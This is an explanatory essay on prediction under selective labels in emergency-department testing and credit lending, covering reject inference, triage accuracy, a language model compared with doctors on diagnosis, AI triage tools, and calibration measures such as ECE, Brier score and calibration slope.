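Taken together, the tests cost about $90,000 per life-year saved, which looks like reasonable value against a common limit of $150,000. But when the tests are grouped by risk, 62% of them exceed that limit. Selective labels hardly affect this over-testing result, though it does depend on the assumption that a test benefits a patient only by leading to treatment. A negative result that sends the doctor looking for the real cause of the pain is therefore counted as having no benefit.

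Under-testing is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown. But an untreated blockage tends to cause further harm, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for heart damage confirmed by a blood test, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths in the 30 days after each visit. If doctors had left high-scoring patients untested because they could see that those patients were fine, these events should have been rare among them.

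Among untested patients as a whole, 1.1% came to recorded harm within the month, below the 2% at which widely used clinical rules call for testing. The rate was 15.6% in the small group with the highest scores and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups make up less than 1% of untested patients, and most people in them came to no recorded harm, but both rates are several times what doctors say they accept. The true figures are probably higher, because the hospital's records miss patients who went elsewhere with their heart attack, and another large hospital was two blocks away.

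Some doctors may have known the risk but judged the patient too frail for an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as advanced cancer. They also checked the untested patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and painless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, even for frail patients. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of those patients had an adverse event. That is lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients in the same risk group, so some of the doctors' choices did reflect information the model didn't have, but it is still above 2%.

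Their other check used the timing of visits. Some triage shifts send more patients for testing than others, and patients do not choose their shift, so those who arrive at the same hour on the same day of the week should be alike on average, whichever team they meet. Across 123,289 first visits, patients who arrived on shifts that tested more were no healthier a year later. Among the highest-risk fifth, however, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a difference of roughly a third.

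That is a very large effect, perhaps too large. The quarter of shifts that tested most sent 32.3% of the highest-risk patients for a test, and the quarter that tested least sent 5.8%. If that gap in testing produced the fall in deaths, about one extra test in eleven saved a life. In the appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment averts about a quarter of the harm. With 43% of tests positive, about one test in fifty would then save a life. The comparison is rough because the two ways of grouping shifts are not identical. Still, chance may have inflated the estimate, or the shifts that tested more may have been better in other ways. The researchers reply that better care in general would have helped lower-risk patients too. They found no sign of that, but more attentive nurses might help the sickest patients most.

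It is much more certain that some patients who should have been tested were not than how many there were. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate the number at 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors did test. Their August 2021 revision had given a single figure of 61%. The low estimate counts only the highest-risk fifth of patients and assumes that every shift could test them as often as the highest-testing quarter of shifts. The high estimate assumes that untested patients would have had the same results as tested patients with the same score. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this naive, and it brings back the problem they had set out to avoid. The low estimate is more reliable. Acting on it would still mean doing 47% fewer tests overall, with 29% of the remaining tests going to patients whom doctors currently don't test.

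The shift comparison gives no evidence about patients whom no shift would test, and it comes from one hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the work on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients and again found both errors. But those insurance records contain no ECGs or shift times, so they could not repeat the check on what doctors knew.

### Refused applicants

Lenders have long known about this problem and usually address it with reject inference, which means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the data. The crudest version assumes every refused applicant would have defaulted. A more refined version, called self-learning, trains a model on funded loans, uses it to label some refused applicants as likely to repay or likely to default, and then retrains on the larger set.

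These labels come from the same model they are meant to correct. If underwriters turned people down for unsteady pay that the file doesn't show, the model will label many of them as good risks, and retraining will then use those guesses as evidence. To limit this, analysts add assumptions from outside the data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), for example, assumes that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones. That is plausible if past refusals were sensible, but less so for a group that underwriters refused out of prejudice.

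The same paper had real outcomes for people whom a lender would normally refuse, which most lenders lack. Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans, supplied records of 59,593 applications. It had accepted 39,579, rejected 18,047, and given loans to the other 1,967 without scoring them. The default rate in this unscored group was 1.7 times the rate on accepted loans.

The unscored group includes people whom Kreditech would have accepted anyway, so those it would have refused must have defaulted more than 1.7 times as often as accepted applicants. If the group had the same mix as ordinary applications, about 31% of which were rejected, the people who would have been refused defaulted a little over three times as often as the accepted ones. A model would predict part of that difference from their worse records, so the ratio does not measure how far off a score trained on accepted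 loans would be. It does show that the assumption held for this lender. Small short-term loans are very different from mortgages, though, so the figure should not be applied to mortgage lending.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful form of self-learning that labels only selected refused applicants. They still found that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve a scoring model, and that lenders would gain much more by correcting how they evaluate models. A lender that compares two models on its funded loans is testing them only on people who have already passed a check, and may pick the model that performs worse across all applicants.

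The most direct alternative is to approve some applicants at random, much as Blattner suggests and as Kreditech in effect did. If a lender randomly approves 100 of 2,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse, and 15 of them default, it can estimate that about 15% of all 2,000 would have defaulted, give or take 7 percentage points. At the gain and loss per mortgage used earlier, the lender would lose $600,000 on those 100 loans, and 15 households would have defaulted on loans that the lender expected to go badly. This probably explains why the Kreditech example involves small loans.

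Another method compares lenders or loan officers who differ in leniency, much as Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 applications, assigned without regard to risk. The strict officer approves 600, of which 18 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of which 40 default. The extra 200 approvals add 22 defaults, so applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve default at about 11%. The default rate among the 200 whom the lenient officer refuses remains unknown.

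This comparison works only if the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus others. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, argue that decision-makers also differ in skill, which makes the comparison invalid. They studied radiologists looking for pneumonia in a dataset of more than 4 million potential cases, according to Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses*. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases, when they should have missed the fewest if radiologists differed only in caution. Similarly, a lenient but unskilled loan officer would approve bad risks whom the strict officer would have refused, and would refuse some good ones, so the 22 extra defaults could no longer be attributed to 200 people near the approval cutoff.

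Lenders can also look at how refused applicants repaid other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgages. This avoids losses from bad loans. But someone can keep up with a car loan because they have no mortgage to pay as well, and the method misses people with no other debts, who often have the thinnest credit files.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) estimates a range of possible risk instead of filling in the missing outcomes. The analyst states how far refused applicants could differ on average from funded ones with the same record. If funded applicants of some kind default at 4%, and the analyst assumes that refused ones default between one and three times as often, the refused applicants' risk lies between 4% and 12%. A 5% threshold falls within that range, so the data are not enough to decide whether to lend to them. The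 width of the range depends entirely on the analyst's assumption, but that assumption is stated openly.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the decision changed them. Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a heart attack within 30 days, which is accurate if they wait for treatment. Doctors treat all of them urgently, which prevents two thirds of the heart attacks, so 10 patients have one. The score now looks three times too high. Of the 90 patients who had no heart attack, 70 would not have had one anyway and 20 avoided one because of treatment, but nobody can tell which patients are in which group.

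The problem gets worse if the hospital retrains the model on these records, because the new model will give such patients a score of 10%. If the hospital reserves urgent treatment for patients above 15%, the next hundred will wait, and thirty of them will have heart attacks.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer call outcomes of this kind "treatment polluted", and their design mostly avoids them. A blockage found during a test was there before anyone treated it, and they counted adverse events as a sign of under-testing only among untested, and so untreated, patients. Because patients in hospital for a test are more likely to receive a heart diagnosis, they counted diagnoses only from day 31 onwards when comparing shifts. Deaths, which they took from Social Security records, needed no such adjustment.

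A hospital can avoid some of the confusion by saying which action a score assumes. A triage nurse needs to know the risk of a heart attack if the patient waits, which differs from the risk with urgent care. Estimating it requires data on similar patients who did wait, but doctors choose who waits, so the estimate is again subject to selective labels. Records from before the hospital adopted the score help a little, although doctors were treating people then too. Making patients wait at random would remove the doctors' selection. This would be indefensible at a 30% risk, but it might be acceptable close to the threshold for urgent care, where doctors disagree about what to do.

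Lenders change outcomes as well. A lender might ask applicants with a predicted 8% risk of default for larger down payments, and find that only 4% of them default. The 8% may still have been correct for the loans they first asked for. To find out, the lender would have to record both the terms each borrower applied for and the terms they got, and would need some similar borrowers who got the original terms.

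## Does machine assistance matter most where outcomes are uncertain?

The usual argument for machine assistance in triage and lending starts from the difficulty of predicting outcomes. People who judge risk on partial information disagree with one another, and some of their mistakes are systematic. A model uses the recorded information in the same way every time. People and models agree in clear cases, so a model can help only in unclear ones. Better predictions then lead to better results for patients and borrowers. If all of this is true, machine assistance matters most where outcomes are most uncertain.

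The argument that machine assistance matters most where outcomes are uncertain is largely right, but when it turns to unclear cases, it confuses outcomes that are hard to predict with decisions that are hard to make. Separating the two changes the conclusion.

### How often nurses misjudge urgency

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Eight doctors and nurses agreed on which treatments, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs, show that a patient was critically ill. The study then compared each patient's triage level with the care that followed. It counted level 3 patients as under-triaged if they needed one of the most critical treatments, and level 2 or 3 patients as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource.

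By this measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. They assigned only 65.9% of the patients who later needed the most critical treatments to levels 1 and 2. Under-triage was three times as common at some hospitals as at others.

The measure relies on hindsight. A patient who looks well at the desk and collapses two hours later counts as under-triaged, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Some of the 32.2% is therefore due to chance, and even the best possible forecaster would not score zero.

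Other errors were associated with facts already on record. Nurses were 18.5% more likely to under-triage Black patients than white patients, after adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and many other factors. Under-triaged level 3 patients needed concentrated dextrose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar, more often than any other emergency drug, and more than half of those who got it were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. A model with access to prescriptions could consistently raise the risk estimate for patients on these drugs, but it would need more information to change their triage level. Among patients taking them, 6,359 were under-triaged and needed dextrose, compared with 533,872 total visits, so moving everyone on insulin up a level would mostly produce false alarms.

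*Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, a study of 108 emergency departments, partly avoids the problem of hindsight. It uses quasi-random assignment, so the patients it compares are alike on average, and it finds a high rate of "inversions", in which sicker patients wait longer than healthier ones. Inversions appear whether the researchers judge sickness by later outcomes or by what was known beforehand, and chance events after triage cannot explain those found using prior information.

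Which clinician is on duty also matters. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared doctors with nurse practitioners, who are nurses qualified to diagnose and treat, in Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients had more preventable hospitalisations. But performance varied more within each profession than between the two, and in 38% of random pairs of one doctor and one nurse practitioner, the nurse practitioner did better.

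Mortgage lending leaves less room for this kind of variation because Desktop Underwriter applies the same rules to every file. Underwriters probably differ mostly on the loans they assess by hand and in their final checks.

### A language model and two doctors reading the same notes

A model improves on people's judgement only if it infers more from the same record. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested whether o1 could do this for 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it.

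The model and two experienced doctors each read the notes from three stages of each patient's visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each stage. Two other doctors, who could rarely tell which lists came from a machine, scored them against the final diagnosis. The table gives the number of patients, out of 76, for whom a list included the right diagnosis or something very close, calculated from the published percentages.

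| Stage | Model | First doctor | Second doctor | Model's lead over the doctors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 | 42 | 38 | 11 |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 47 | 40 | 11.5 |
| Admission to hospital | 62 | 60 | 53 | 5.5 |

The model's average lead over the two doctors was about the same at triage and the middle stage, then halved by admission, when the notes were fullest. This drop is clearer than the pattern Brodeur and colleagues describe, in which the lead is widest at triage, where there is least information. That was true of the first doctor, but the second was furthest behind at the middle stage.

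This fits the idea that a model helps most when information is scarce, but the doctors' training may explain it just as well. Both were internists, who mostly treat patients after admission. Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that the doctors fell behind at the stages emergency doctors usually handle and nearly caught up at the stage internists know best. With only two doctors, it is impossible to separate these explanations. The two also differed from each other by four to seven patients at each stage, so the model's lead might have been noticeably different against another pair.

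*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in more detail. The experiment included only patients whom the hospital admitted, so the results don't show how the model would handle the many people who can safely go home. At triage the model read the nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis and chosen urgency level, so the study did not test whether it could replace the nurse's judgement. The model and the doctors worked from text alone, without anything a doctor would have learned from looking at the patient. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

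Panthagani mainly criticizes the task, because an emergency doctor tries to find conditions that could kill the patient, including unlikely ones. A list of five diagnoses that includes heart attack but omits heartburn may score badly and still be right for triage. She would rather measure how often a model misses deadly conditions. Another experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes close to this, using 18 teaching cases with known "cannot-miss" diagnoses. From triage information alone, a preview version of o1 listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model), senior doctors or trainees. A test with 18 cases could easily miss a real difference, but the model's large lead in naming the final diagnosis does not carry over to this one.

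The evidence that models are consistent is stronger. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview for the probability of disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases, 100 times for each question, and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians. The clinicians' answers varied much more, partly because they came from many people rather than one model, but a hospital that adopts one model still gets the more uniform answers.

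Uniformity also spreads mistakes, because a model that underestimates the risk for some kind of patient does so on every shift, whereas nurses who err in different directions do not all fail the same people. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the Boston study does not analyse where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms.

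### What it costs to be on the wrong side of the threshold

The costs behind the decision threshold show which cases are worth getting right. For a patient with probability p of a dangerous condition, the expected cost of waiting exceeds that of urgent care by

p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_false = (C_false + C_miss) × p − C_false

The threshold t is C_false / (C_false + C_miss), so C_false equals (C_false + C_miss) × t. The difference is then (C_false + C_miss) × (p − t). Below the threshold it is negative, which means that urgent care is the costlier choice. On either side, the expected cost of making the wrong choice is

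(C_false + C_miss) × |p − t|

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is a 2% probability of having the condition. For a patient with probability p, the extra expected harm from making the wrong choice is 50 × |p − 0.02|, measured in false alarms. This is zero at 2%, 0.5 at 3%, 4 at 10% and 24 at 50%.

A model adds most when a person would have put a case on one side of the decision threshold and the true risk is far over on the other. An uncertain outcome is not enough to make assistance valuable. If the threshold is 2%, a patient with a 50% risk has the most uncertain outcome possible, but the decision is easy because the risk is 25 times the threshold. A close decision is not enough either. For a patient whose risk is exactly 2%, both choices have the same expected loss, so the best model would do no better than a coin toss.

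Suppose a nurse estimates a 1.5% risk for each of 1,000 patients, which is correct on average, and has them all wait. Fifteen have the condition, and missing them does as much harm as 735 false alarms. A model finds 50 patients among them with a 20% risk, ten of whom have the condition. Seeing those 50 urgently leaves five misses and 40 false alarms, which together do as much harm as 285 false alarms. The model therefore reduces the harm by the equivalent of 450 false alarms, or 9 for each patient it moved, which matches the formula (50 × 0.18).

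Suppose the nurse sees another 1,000 patients with a 40% risk, and the model splits them into 500 at 70% and 500 at 10%. This split provides far more information, removing 0.09 from the variance of the outcome, compared with about 0.002 in the first group. But all these patients were already getting urgent care and still should, so no decision changes and nothing is saved.

For the earlier lender with $3,000 to gain and $57,000 to lose, the expected cost of a wrong choice is $60,000 × |p − 0.05|, where p is the applicant's probability of default. Wrongly refusing an applicant with a 4.5% risk of default costs the lender an expected $300. Suppose the lender refuses 100 applicants whose credit records put them all at 8%, and a model with access to their bank statements finds that 40 of them are at 2%. Lending to those 40 earns an expected $1,800 each, or $72,000 in total.

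People and models do not always agree in cases that seem clear. The most harmful errors occur when a case wrongly seems clear to the person. Sax and colleagues found patients with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs at triage level 4, and patients with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at level 3. Hindsight makes such cases look more obvious than they were at triage, but the heart-attack study identified untested patients at high risk using only what was on record at that point.

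When beds are scarce, the effective threshold for admission rises to the risk of the last patient to get a bed, which might be 15%. A model that can distinguish a patient with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk is then very useful, but on a quiet night both would get a bed anyway.

The formula also applies to the model's mistakes. If a model estimates a 0.4% risk for a patient whose real risk is 10%, and the nurse makes the patient wait as a result, the expected harm is equivalent to four false alarms. If the nurse would have chosen urgent care without the model, the assistance caused that harm.

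### From better predictions to better care

Few studies of triage tools measure what happens after a hospital starts using one. Taylor and colleagues did so for a tool that estimates a patient's risk of critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. The software converts these probabilities into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5. It assigns levels 1 and 2 using thresholds on the risks of critical care and surgery, and levels 3 to 5 using the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and may overrule it.

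Three emergency departments in one American health system adopted the tool at different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) compares the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after it at each site. The comparison covers 174,648 visits, or 170,723 without the patients who left early.

After adoption, the share of patients at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. About 22,700 patients were at levels 1 and 2 in each period. Most of the change therefore came from the crowded middle of the scale, where nurses had been least able to tell patients apart. Many of these patients could go to a fast-track area without a bed. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other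 differences.

The study did not randomise patients, nurses or shifts to use the tool, so other changes between the two periods, such as the season, staffing and the course of the pandemic, could have affected the results. The staggered launch dates help, because one outside event is unlikely to have coincided with all three. Adjustment also helps, but only with differences that the hospitals recorded.

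The visit numbers are one reason for caution. Levin and colleagues attribute the 9.6% rise in visits to the capacity that shorter stays created. But if the tool shortened stays by 5%, that would make room for only about 5% more visits. The rest of the rise probably had other causes, such as patients returning after the pandemic. The paper lists Levin and two other authors as working at Danaher Diagnostics, so a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be stronger evidence.

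A shorter median stay is good for a hospital, and revenue across the three sites rose by $15.4 million. But a shorter median stay is not evidence that critically ill patients reached a doctor sooner, because they are a small minority and their waits barely affect the median. Moving patients to levels 4 and 5 is an improvement only if they belonged there.

Ashour (2026) systematically reviewed 27 studies, but only four could be combined in a meta-analysis of how well the models predict critical illness or deterioration in adults. The pooled AUC was 0.874. Nearly all the variation in AUC (94.4%) reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so a new hospital should expect an AUC between about 0.80 and 0.92. In four studies that compared a model directly with ordinary triage, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

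Many of the studies reported calibration poorly or never tested the model at another hospital. Ashour concludes that the results do not establish that the models improve decisions at the thresholds hospitals use, or improve patient outcomes.

From modelling, Ashour also estimated that such tools might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Even the least favourable combination, 120 extra false alarms for 12 fewer misses, adds only ten false alarms per miss avoided, which is worthwhile if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. But a department could also reduce misses and increase false alarms by telling its nurses to be more cautious, without any software. To show that the model predicts better, a study would have to find that it adds fewer false alarms per miss avoided than extra caution does.

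Better predictions can also fail to improve decisions. In the earlier research that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on six diagnostic cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%.

### How much room chance leaves

If heart attacks and loan defaults are partly random, a model may help least in the cases with the most uncertain outcomes. The Fragile Families contest is some evidence for this, since the best models barely beat a simple benchmark.

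Chance limits accuracy, but it doesn't affect the forecaster's own mistake. That mistake is a separate term in the formula for squared error, (q − r)², where q is the forecast and r is the risk the evidence supports. Suppose a patient's record supports a 10% risk of heart attack, and nothing more can be known that day. Three nurses would estimate the risk at 1%, 10% and 30%. If patients wait when their estimated risk is below 2%, the nurse who says 1% makes this patient wait, and the expected net harm is equal to that of four false alarms. A model that estimates 10% every time prevents this, even though it can't predict which of ten such patients will have a heart attack.

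The benefit therefore depends on how erratic people's estimates are, and studies of triage suggest that they are often quite erratic. The model's sophistication matters much less. Where most of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, a simple score that everyone applies the same way may provide nearly all the benefit, as the benchmark did in the contest.

### What people see that the model does not

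Nurses and doctors have information that never enters the record, such as a patient's colour or a hesitation before answering. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the Boston study, says that language models are good at combining information a doctor has gathered but "not at all good" at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient.

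*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) sets out a statistical test of whether human experts add predictive information that no algorithm could reproduce from the recorded features. The test compares cases with identical recorded features. Suppose there are ten pairs of patients, the two patients in each pair have identical records, and only one of them turned out to need treatment. A doctor who knew nothing beyond the records would pick the right patient about half the time, and would have only about a 1% chance (11 in 1,024) of picking correctly in nine or more pairs. If she did that well, it would be strong evidence that she knew something that was not in the records.

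The paper applies its test to emergency doctors treating patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel, a condition for which hospitals commonly use a risk score. Its results favour having experts work with an algorithm, even where the algorithm is much more accurate on its own. A doctor can have information the score lacks and still be less accurate on average, because she also makes mistakes the score avoids. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for the doctor and the score to do better together, because the hospital still has to find a way to combine them.

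Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. More than 500 nurses and a machine-learning model predicted which patients the hospital would admit. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

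The two results can both be right. The Mount Sinai nurses were predicting at triage, after a short look at the patient, while doctors who treat a bleeding patient may have learned much more. Admission is also a decision that staff make partly by habit, so a model trained on more than a million past visits can learn those habits without learning who needed a bed. Neither study shows whether human judgement adds something in general. A hospital would have to test this with its own staff and the outcome it wants to predict, using cases where that outcome was recorded whichever way the staff decided.

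### When a test is worth more than a forecast

A nurse who is unsure about a patient can sometimes get more information instead of trying to make a better prediction. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients from the same Californian departments who had a heart attack visible on the ECG, bleeding around the brain, or aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). By the researchers' hindsight measure, nurses under-triaged 36.7% of them.

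Staff ordered an ECG for heart attack patients within a median of five minutes whether or not the nurse had chosen the right triage level, because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for getting a rapid ECG. The comparison is imperfect. The measure counted patients who reached the catheterization unit within an hour as under-triaged unless the nurse had chosen level 1, so some "under-triaged" patients were among those who got the fastest care. Still, about one in six heart attack patients got level 3, and the rapid ECG seems to have mattered more for them than the triage level.

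Aortic dissection was different. Fewer than half of the patients had chest pain as a main complaint, and confirming the diagnosis takes a CT scan, which is too slow and costly to give everyone. Doctors ordered the scan about nine minutes later for under-triaged patients than for others, ordered drugs to slow the heart about 18 minutes later, and moved them on for further treatment 64 minutes later. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that dissections near the heart kill 0.5% to 2% of patients for each hour after symptoms begin, so an hour's delay is serious. Vaguer symptoms may explain some of the delay, since they would mislead the nurse and also slow the doctor, although the researchers adjusted for the main complaint and vital signs.

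A better forecast at triage could help more with aortic dissection than with heart attacks, even if the two were equally hard to predict. An ECG is cheap enough to give to everyone with chest pain, and within minutes it can raise the estimated probability of a heart attack from a few per cent to near certainty. For dissection, clinicians have to decide whom to scan, and a model that raises a patient's estimated risk from 0.5% to 10% could change that decision.

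Lenders face a similar choice between a better model and better information. More flexible models hardly helped in Blattner and Nelson's tests, so if a lender is about to refuse an applicant with little credit history, a record of rent payments will probably help the applicant more than a new algorithm would.

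## Calibration: when a stated probability can be believed

A patient with a 3% risk score belongs on the urgent side of a 2% threshold, but only if about three in a hundred such patients really have the condition. A score is calibrated if this holds at every value it takes. Formally, for each value s,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

The formula describes groups of cases that share a score, not single cases. If a model gives 10% to each of the hundred look-alike patients in the earlier example, it is calibrated whether each patient's risk was 10% or ten of them were certain from the start to have a heart attack and the other ninety were certain not to.

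Calibration differs from discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores, and from accuracy, the share of cases that a yes-or-no prediction gets right. Suppose 27 of every 1,000 patients at an emergency department have a dangerous condition. A program that gives every patient a probability of 2.7% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it doesn't help a nurse decide whom to see first. A program that predicts "no" for every patient is 97.3% accurate but misses all 27 patients with the condition.

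### A thousand visits

The table below shows a more realistic score for the same department.

| Score | Patients | Events the score implies | Actual events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 8 | 1% |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 9 | 6% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20% |

The usual one-number summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequency across score bands, weighted by the size of each band. Here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The ECE is small because 80% of patients are in a band with no error and only one in twenty is in the band scored at 40%. But patients in that band have half the risk that the score implies, and staff make their most urgent decisions about them.

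Chance could explain part of the gap, because the top band has only fifty patients. Ten events among them would be unsurprising if the true risk were anywhere from about 11% to 33%. That range excludes 40%, so the score almost certainly overstates the risk in that band. The range for the middle band is about 3% to 11%, so the score of 10% may be right.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the top band, each of the ten patients with the condition adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the total, and each of the other forty adds 0.4² = 0.16. The average over all 1,000 visits is 0.0266.

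The Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each band's stated and observed frequency. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Here it is 0.15 × 0.04² + 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.0022. Resolution is the average squared distance between each band's observed frequency and the overall rate of 2.7%, so it measures how well the score separates patients by their actual risk. Here it is 0.0019. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.027 × 0.973 = 0.0263, and no score can change it. The total is 0.0022 − 0.0019 + 0.0263 = 0.0266.

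The program that gives everyone 2.7% has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.0263. It beats the score in the table, whose reliability error is slightly larger than its resolution. Correcting that score's scale while keeping the same patients in the same bands would lower its Brier score to 0.0244.

The Brier score's expected value is best when a model reports the true probabilities, so a developer cannot expect to improve it by reporting different ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call measures with this property "proper". They reviewed 32 measures and found that accuracy, among others, lacks the property at any decision threshold other than 50% or the base rate. This matters in triage, where thresholds are usually far from 50%.

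But the Brier score weights errors of the same size equally, whichever decision they affect. The net benefit calculation below shows that the score in the table is much more useful than the base rate to a nurse working with a 2% threshold, even though its Brier score is worse.

### Why the ECE depends on the bands

A hospital's scores rarely take only three values, so they have to be grouped to calculate the ECE, and the grouping affects the result. Suppose the 800 patients at 1% were actually 400 at 0.5% and 400 at 1.5%, and all eight events happened to patients at 0.5%. If all 800 are in one band, the average score and the observed frequency are both 1%, so the gap is zero. If the two groups are in separate bands, each has a gap of 1.5 percentage points, and the ECE for the whole department rises from 0.016 to 0.028. The wide band hid the fact that 400 patients with a score of 0.5% had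 a real risk of 2%, right at the threshold.

Very narrow bands cause the opposite error. If fifty patients each have a true risk of 20% and a score of 20%, and each is in a band alone, every band has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%. If ten of them have the outcome, as expected, the gap is 80 points for those ten and 20 points for the other forty, so the ECE is 0.32 even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

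Both problems occur in practice. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that the usual 15 bands understated the error for some models and datasets. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) showed that the ECE can be too high or too low when the number of cases is limited, and that adding bands does not always help. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested a language model whose stated confidence was nearly always 90, 95 or 100. Moving from 10 bands to 20 changed its ECE by about 13% of its value.

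According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bands grows only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so a hospital needs eight times as many patients to justify twice as many bands. Some newer methods, such as the one in *V-ECE* (2026), replace the bands with a second model that learns how the outcome depends on the score. This avoids an arbitrary choice of bands, but the result then depends on how well the second model learns. An ECE reported without the number of bands and cases is therefore hard to interpret, and ECEs from different studies are hard to compare.

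### The calibration slope

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. Mean calibration requires the average score to match the overall rate. The score in the table fails this test, since it implies 43 events and there were 27. Weak calibration also requires that the scores be neither too spread out nor too bunched together. Moderate calibration, the definition given at the start, requires the score to match the observed rate at every value of the score. Strong calibration requires this match for every combination of patient characteristics, which raises the separate question of what a score means for groups and individuals.

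Analysts test for weak calibration with a regression on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50% and about −2.2 at 10%. The analyst fits a line

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score

and a calibrated score gives a = 0 and b = 1. The coefficient b is the calibration slope. For the thousand visits, the fit gives a = −1.07 and b = 0.77. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that puts patients near 100% when 75% of them have the outcome, and near 0% when 25% do. Models often behave like this on new patients if they have learned chance patterns in their training data.

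The slope catches an error that the ECE of 0.016 made look trivial, but a slope of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration. A score that doubles everyone's odds, so that a patient with a 10% risk gets 18%, has a slope of exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Cut-offs for the slope can also be too lenient. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, a test of a triage score for children at two Kenyan hospitals, counted any slope of at least 0.7 as good calibration. Our earlier score would pass that test, although it gives the sickest patients twice their true risk.

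Even the direction of a calibration error is easy to get wrong. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56, an intercept of −1.83 and an ECE of 0.341, and concludes that the model underestimated risk. But with that slope and intercept, a score of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 14%, so the model overestimated risk at that score. The ECE, an average gap of 34 points, would also be impossible if the average score had been below 14.7%, the share of women who had the condition. A plot of observed frequency against the score would have shown the direction, and Van Calster and colleagues list such a plot among the essentials of any report.

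### Calibration at the threshold, and net benefit

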